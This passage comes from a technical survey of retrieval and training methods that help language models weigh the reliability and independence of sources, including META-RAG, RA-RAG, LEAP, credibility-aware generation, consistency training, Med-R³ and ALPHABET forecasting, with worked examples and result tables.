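Giving models articles they had ranked themselves lowered accuracy at all four model sizes. In the two largest models, META-RAG raised accuracy above the level reached with no articles, but only by 2 to 3 points. Even that gain is slightly overstated, because each META-RAG figure is the best of four runs with one to four articles. The study's headline gain of 11.4 points is for Llama 3 8B and compares META-RAG with randomly chosen articles. Compared with using no articles, the gain in that model was 5.3 points.

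Stronger models may gain even less. Sun and colleagues mention that GPT-4o-mini, an old model, was right more than 90% of the time without any articles.

Removing only the reliability ratings from the system lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 44.0% to 40.0%, while removing only the comparison with the patient lowered it to 34.7%. A study's fit to the patient may therefore matter more than its reliability rating, though with only 300 questions, the smaller drop could be due to chance.

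META-RAG also removes the articles that contribute most to disagreement, unless their reliability score is high enough. Under GRADE, unexplained disagreement lowers the certainty of the evidence, but deleting the conflicting studies makes the remaining evidence look more certain than it is. If a sound study scores too low because of its publication type, the filter may remove the one article that could have corrected the others.

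### Inferring reliability from agreement

Most websites have no rating and don't fit a medical hierarchy. RA-RAG, which Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, introduced, estimates reliability by comparing sources with one another. No person has to check the facts. The procedure is:

1. Ask a set of test questions, and have a model answer each one separately from each source's documents.
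2. Give all the sources equal weight and let them vote on each answer.
3. Estimate each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Questions it can't answer don't count.
4. Give each source a new weight, which is the number of sources times its reliability, minus 1. Repeat the vote with these weights until they settle.

For a new question, the program goes down the list from the most reliable source until it has answers from four, then takes a weighted vote.

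This works well when bad sources make different mistakes. In one test, seven of nine sources were right only 10% of the time and the other two were right 90% of the time. Llama 3 8B answered 56% of the questions correctly with RA-RAG, 33% with an unweighted vote, and 29% with ordinary retrieval. RA-RAG did as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliability.

The two good sources could outweigh the bad ones because the bad ones rarely agreed. Hwang and colleagues generated each source independently and drew each wrong answer at random from nine options, so two wrong sources gave the same answer only about one time in nine. The test did not include copying between sources, which is common in real news.

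To see the effect of copying, suppose five websites answer ten test questions about port disputes. Two do their own reporting and get every question right. The other three reprint a blog that gets only four right.

On those six questions, the blog's answer wins by three votes to two. The reprints match the winning answer every time, so the program rates them 100% reliable. The two reporting sites match it only four times out of ten, so it rates them 40% reliable. In fact, the reprints are 40% reliable and the reporting sites 100%. Each reprint now has a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4, and each reporting site has a weight of 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1. The blog therefore wins the next round by 12 to 2, and the error becomes permanent.

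RA-RAG has no step that checks whether the sources are independent, so a developer would have to group the copies before the first vote.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the estimates on real sources. GPT-4o-mini checked statements by two politicians and posts from an account that shares breaking news against results from Google News. The actual figures come from fact-checks:

| Source | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability |
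|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Breaking-news account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are fairly close, but the search results may have included published fact-checks of the same statements, which would make the task much easier. The method was less accurate on individual claims from the news account, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the small number of other sources on recent events. Forecasters often face the same shortage. The ratings also need regular updates, and if someone hacked a reliable account, it would keep its high rating until the next update.

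### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, leave even less of the weighing to the model. In their system, published in September 2026, a model reads each piece of evidence but never makes the forecast. After an agent has collected the evidence, LEAP works as follows:

1. Starting estimate. If there is a good numerical history, such as past share prices, a program calculates the estimate from it. Otherwise, a model usually gives one without seeing the evidence.
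2. Reading. The model sees the question and one item of evidence, and labels how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer. It does this several times, and the item counts for less if the labels disagree.
3. Conversion. A fixed table turns the labels into likelihoods.
4. Grouping. The model also names the origin of each item, and the program keeps only one item per origin.
5. Combination. The program applies Bayes' rule to the starting estimate and the remaining items.

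In one of the conversion tables, "strong support" means the item has an 85% chance of appearing if the answer is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A forecaster who starts with a 20% chance of a dock strike would move to 59% after one such report and 89% after two, unless the program detects that the second is a rewrite of the first.

LEAP gives only modest weight to source quality. For numerical forecasts, each item gets a margin of error, which the program multiplies by 0.80 for a top-tier source and 1.15 for a third-tier one. An item's weight depends on the inverse square of that margin, so other things being equal, the top-tier source counts (1.15/0.80)² ≈ 2.1 times as much. By the same calculation, an item that measures the target directly counts about 32 times as much as background information. The developers chose these numbers and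 fixed them before the final tests.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt that gave the same model the same evidence all at once. Of the 347 questions, 157 were forecasts and the rest were research questions with known answers. Each Brier score below is an average over all the answer options, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those for yes-or-no forecasts.

| Model | Accuracy, single prompt | Accuracy, LEAP | Brier score, single prompt | Brier score, LEAP |
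|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

Accuracy improved for all five models, and the Brier score improved clearly for two. When the researchers applied LEAP to evidence that four existing agent systems had collected, the average Brier score fell from 0.481 to 0.316.

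In further tests with GPT-5.4 Mini on 60 of the questions, the single prompt had a Brier score of 0.269 and LEAP scored 0.206. Adding LEAP's starting estimate to the single prompt improved its score to 0.251, so the estimate explains part of LEAP's advantage. Without a starting estimate, LEAP did worse than the single prompt, at 0.281. Halving or doubling the strength of all the likelihoods made little difference, so the exact numbers in the tables may not matter much.

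None of these models was among the strongest available. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol can already combine dependent reports almost perfectly when a prompt gives them the numbers, so doing the arithmetic for them may help less.

### How LEAP handles copies

The researchers tested three ways of grouping the evidence on the same 60 questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer was right.

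| Grouping | Items kept per question | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| By origin, as named by the model | 4.4 | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| By website | 3.7 | 0.214 | 0.080 |

Both kinds of grouping helped. Grouping by website did nearly as well as grouping by origin, although it misses copies of a wire story on five sites and wrongly merges separate reports from one site. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using fewer items, which makes the forecasts more cautious, rather than from recognising copies.

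The model names each item's origin without seeing the other items. If a rewrite doesn't credit the original story, the model is unlikely to name the same origin for both. The program ignores word order, punctuation and common words such as "the" when it compares the names, but any other difference between the names puts two items in separate groups. Chen and colleagues show that grouping improves forecasts, but don't measure how often the named origins are correct.

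When the program finds a match, it discards all but one of the matching items. That is right for exact copies but too strict for a story that repeats an earlier report and adds new reporting. LEAP also gives items less weight when several favour the same answer, even if they have different origins, so it may undervalue real corroboration.

### When a label is wrong

Mistakes are easier to find in LEAP than in a single prompt, because the program can remove an item and recalculate the forecast exactly. On a question about identifying a cathedral, the single prompt gave the wrong answer with 85% confidence. LEAP gave the right answer with 54% confidence, and its record showed that one misleading search result had lowered that figure by 25 points.

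In a forecast of Apple's highest share price on a given day, the model wrongly treated an analyst's $190 target as an estimate of that day's price. The program rejected the figure because it was too far from recent prices of about $251. This check works only when there is a reliable numerical history. LEAP's final forecast of $250.16 was slightly further from the actual price of $249.41 than the single prompt's forecast of $249.00, so a forecast that is easier to inspect isn't always more accurate.

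A fabricated article would be harder to catch. It may look like strong support to a model that reads it alone and can't check whether other outlets reported the event. The supervisor in the AIA Forecaster sometimes caught this problem because it could compare sources. Chen and colleagues didn't test LEAP on fabricated evidence. A possible fix is to have a second model check the items for copies and missing corroboration before the program combines them.

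## Training models to weigh evidence

Developers have to supply prompts and ratings every time a model runs, but training changes the model itself, so it might later weigh evidence without them. What the model learns depends on what the training rewards. Researchers have trained models to follow credibility tags, ignore copies, look for stronger types of study, and forecast accurately.

### Following credibility tags

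Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models on documents tagged as high, medium or low in credibility. They had found that models of the time, including ChatGPT, made little use of such tags in a prompt. They call their method credibility-aware generation, and it has three steps:

1. Tagging. A search program scores how well each document or sentence matches a question, and the scores determine the tags.
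2. Explaining. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the tagged documents and the right answer. It writes an explanation that discusses the documents and their tags and ends with the answer.
3. Fine-tuning. The researchers continue the training of an existing model, such as Llama 2 or Mistral, on these explanations.

The training tags therefore measured relevance, not reliability. In the tests, the tags also reflected each article's age and source. Outdated articles dropped one or more levels, and fabricated articles always got the tag "low".

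The table shows how often three versions of Llama 2 7B gave the right answer. All three had the tags in their prompts.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Questions that need several documents | News, mostly outdated or irrelevant | News, three-quarters fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.6% | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Trained on the same questions, without tags or explanations | 33.4% | 58.9% | 38.3% |
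| Trained with tags and explanations | 57.8% | 82.6% | 44.2% |

On fabricated news, ordinary training produced 17 of the 23 points of improvement. The final score is still low for a four-option test, where guessing would get 25%, especially since the tags identified every fake. A Mistral model with the same training reached 61.3%.

Some of the benefit may also come from reasoning about the documents before answering. When Pan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to do that, without any training, its score on outdated news rose from 67.3% to 80.6%.

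The trained models depend heavily on the tags. In one test, the researchers replaced the search program's tags with perfect ones, marking documents that contained the needed evidence "high" and all others "low". The 7B model's average score on three sets of questions rose from 46.6% to 61.0%. The model has learned only to use the tags, so a person or another program still has to judge the sources.

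### Answering as if nothing had been repeated

Consistency training doesn't need tags. Schuster and colleagues used it on the bias they had found towards repeated records.

The researchers first tried two prompts. One instructed the models to identify which sources supported each option and assess their credibility. The other added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". Both reduced the bias, the second slightly more. But with the second prompt, only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, ranked sources as it had without repetition.

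They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models. The method uses two copies of the model, a "teacher" that never changes and a "student" that learns. Training minimises this loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. In both terms, the teacher's input contains each record only once, so the student can minimise the loss only by answering as if no record had been repeated.

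Suppose a newspaper and a private person give different dates of birth, and the teacher gives the newspaper's date a 70% chance. The student also gives it 70% when each record appears once, but only 40% when the person's record appears twice. The first term is 0 and the second divergence is 0.18, so the loss is about 0.15. Answering 50% every time would also remove the effect of repetition, but the loss would be 0.08. The loss is zero only if the student answers 70% both with and without the repeated record.

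The training set had 1,500 conflicts, and training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A final round of training used only the first term, to help the student keep its original preferences. The table shows results before and after training, in percentage points and averaged over seven runs. The "after" figures also reflect the prompt about credibility, so they don't show the effect of training alone.

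| Conflict | Effect of repetition | Preference for the government source |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, while 72.5% of the original preference remained. In the second row, the preference for the government source nearly tripled. The prompt might explain that increase, but the teacher's answers can't.

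The method preserves the teacher's preferences, including mistaken ones. It could also make a model give too little weight to agreement between sources, because training that treats every identical record as a copy can't teach the model to recognise independent reports.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that in their simple setting, deleting the duplicates would have worked too. They don't know whether the training would help with real documents, where copies are often reworded.

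### Rewarding stronger types of study

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. *Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to search a medical library and answer questions. The 10,521 training questions came from medical exams and records of rare diseases.

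Training had three stages. The first rewarded medical reasoning, the second added a reward for good searches, and the third rewarded only correct answers in the right format. In the second stage, DeepSeek-V3 assigned each document the model found to one of six levels:

| Level | Type of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review or pooled analysis | 6 |
| 2 | Randomised trial | 5 |
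| 3 | Cohort study, which follows groups of people | 4 |
| 4 | Case-control study, which compares people with and without a condition | 3 |
| 5 | Case report or series of cases | 2 |
| 6 | Expert opinion | 1 |

The quality reward is the average number of points per document. If a model finds a review, two trials, a case report and an expert opinion, it earns (6 + 5 + 5 + 2 + 1)/5 = 3.8. Another part of the search reward measures how much of the model's reasoning comes from the documents it found.

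Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.0% on nine sets of medical questions with the full method and 54.2% without the quality reward. A general method for training models to search averaged 50.0% on the same questions. The quality reward may therefore account for about 2 points of the 6-point advantage, though a difference that small could be partly chance.

Lu and colleagues also report that their version of Qwen3-8B scored 62.2% and GPT-4o-mini scored 55.4%, a relative difference of 12.22%.

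This reward probably doesn't teach a model to judge quality. A badly run trial earns 5 points and a careful cohort study earns 4, so looking for flaws doesn't raise the model's reward. During this stage, the model could probably raise its reward by adding "systematic review" to every search. The reward also depends on which documents the model finds, not on how much weight it gives them. A model could find five excellent reviews and base its answer on a case report without losing any quality points.

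About 44% of the library's documents are Wikipedia entries or books. The scale doesn't fit them because they aren't studies, but DeepSeek-V3 still had to give them a level.

The quality reward did not appear to hurt performance on rare diseases, even though case reports may be the best evidence there. Removing the reward lowered accuracy on the two rare-disease tests by 0.6 and 3.0 points. But all the tests scored answers, so they can't show whether the model had learned to prefer sound studies or had simply found more useful pages.

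### Replaying old news

A forecasting model can be rewarded for accuracy once the outcome is known, so nobody has to rank its sources. Waiting for outcomes would make training very slow, so *Forecast-Dojo* replays past events. It contains 1,568 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million news articles.

An agent gets each question at several past dates, usually between three and ten. It can search for articles, read them and run calculations, but it sees only articles dated up to that day. It then gives a probability for each possible outcome. The outcome is already known, so the environment can score the forecast at once. The training questions closed before March 2026, and the test questions ran from March to May.

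These Brier scores add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the usual scores for yes-or-no questions. On the test questions, a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability scored 0.771, the market scored 0.498, and the best of 12 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546.

In a first training experiment, a small Qwen model learned to imitate a larger model's recorded research. It went from using its tools 1.4 times per forecast to 3.7, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, which is still only slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability. Imitation also passes on the larger model's habits, good or bad, including how it weighs sources.

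To reduce repeated coverage, the archive's builders removed articles with nearly identical text and articles with the same title published within a week of each other. An agent trained on the archive will rarely see plain reprints, so it gets little practice at discounting them.

### Learning from what happened

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this environment to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from July 2025, by reinforcement learning. The 1,028 training events date from August 2025 onwards, so the model couldn't have memorised their outcomes. It makes several attempts at the same question on the same date. Each attempt is rewarded according to its Brier score, and training raises the probability of attempts whose reward is above the group's average.

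The standard version of this algorithm also divides the rewards by how much they vary within the group. Ye and colleagues left that step out because it distorts probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance of a dock strike, and the model's attempts cluster around 80%. If the strike doesn't happen, the attempts' scores vary about four times as much as they do if it happens. Dividing by that variation cuts the relative weight of the "no strike" outcome to a quarter, so training pushes the model towards:

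0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4) = 94%

In experiments, the extra step made forecasts overconfident, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. A training method can therefore make calibration worse even when its reward is sound.

Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the test questions from *Forecast-Dojo* and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model with the same tools, scored 0.624 and 0.497, respectively. Training with only one date per event produced a smaller improvement, to 0.668 on *Forecast-Dojo*.

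To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers saved the articles the model collected before and after training, then gave each set to four readers that couldn't search. AlphaBet is the trained model, and lower scores are better.

| Reader | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
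| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

The trained model's articles improved every reader's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained reader scored better than the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060, but it was already ahead by 0.035 when neither had any articles. More than half of its advantage therefore doesn't depend on the articles, and may come from better starting estimates or less extreme answers.

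The remaining improvement, about 0.025, appears only when there are articles to read. Some of it may come from weighing sources better, and some from understanding the articles better or using dates more carefully. The better articles don't prove that the model had learned to recognise reliable sources either, because they may just have been more relevant or recent.

A separate comparison suggests that training searching and forecasting together helps. OpenForecaster, an earlier method, trains a model on articles retrieved for it. When GLM-4.5-Air was trained this way and then had to search for itself, it used its tools less than the untrained model and scored slightly worse (0.765 against 0.731, where lower is better).

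### Comparing the training signals

Each method needs something different from the developer and leaves a different gap:

| Training signal | What the developer needs | What the model may fail to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility tags | Tags for every document, in training and in use | How to judge an untagged source |
| Consistency | Copies made for the purpose | That independent agreement is evidence |
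| Type of study | A program that labels documents | How to tell a sound study from a flawed one |
| Outcomes | Resolved questions that are newer than the model | Which sources deserved trust |

Outcomes are the only one of these signals that directly rewards accurate forecasts, but they are noisy. In the dockworkers example, counting the copied story as independent worsened the Brier score by 0.09 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.30 from question to question. To make that average penalty two standard errors above zero would take about this many questions:

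(2 × 0.30 / 0.09)² ≈ 44

If copies matter on one question in twenty, nearly 900 questions would be needed, which is most of AlphaBet's training events. Adding more attempts or dates doesn't help, because all the forecasts for one event share the same outcome. AlphaBet's training data covers 3,965 combinations of event and date but at most 1,028 independent outcomes.

Developers who replay old news don't have to wait for each result, but their questions go out of date. A model released in late 2026 may already have been trained on reports of what happened in 2025, so its developers would need newer events.

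Outcome rewards also may not teach a model about source quality. If nearly all the articles in an archive are genuine, a model loses little reward by treating everything it reads as true. It might also learn to rely on an outlet's name, much as the small models that Song and colleagues trained learned to prefer one invented shop.

A reward based on the type of study gives feedback immediately, without waiting to see how a question turned out. But it can teach the model to look for a study-type label instead of good evidence. To prevent this, a developer could add pairs of trials, one sound and one flawed, and give a higher reward for relying on the sound one. Someone would first have to grade the trials, and even trained raters often disagree about which ones are flawed.

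Consistency training avoids both the noise and the grading, because the developer makes the copies and knows that they add no information. It could be combined with outcome rewards, for example by taking points from a forecaster whenever a reprinted article moves its probability. The training would also need cases where a second outlet did its own reporting and the forecast should move, so that the forecaster doesn't learn to ignore all agreement between sources.

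### New sources and new subjects

A model that has learned to weigh evidence should be able to do so with unfamiliar sources and subjects. All four training studies tested some kind of transfer, but none tested exactly this kind.

Pan and colleagues changed both the task and the meaning of the tags between training and testing. Their models had trained on relevance, yet they also improved on outdated and fabricated news, although the models still had tags to follow.

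Schuster and colleagues trained their model with newspapers and private individuals as the sources, then tested it with governments and social media users. The lower repetition bias carried over to the new sources and to new invented people, places and events. But the test used the same format as the training, with conflicting tables and two possible answers.

In the medical study, the quality reward seemed to help slightly more on unfamiliar benchmarks. Removing it lowered the average score by 2.4 points on those and by 1.4 points on benchmarks similar to the training questions. The unfamiliar benchmarks were still about medicine and used the same library.

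AlphaBet's improvement carried over to later events and to a second benchmark, but both tests used the same kind of news archive. Running Zhang and colleagues' history-swap test before and after forecasting training would check more directly whether the model had started to give more weight to sources with better track records.
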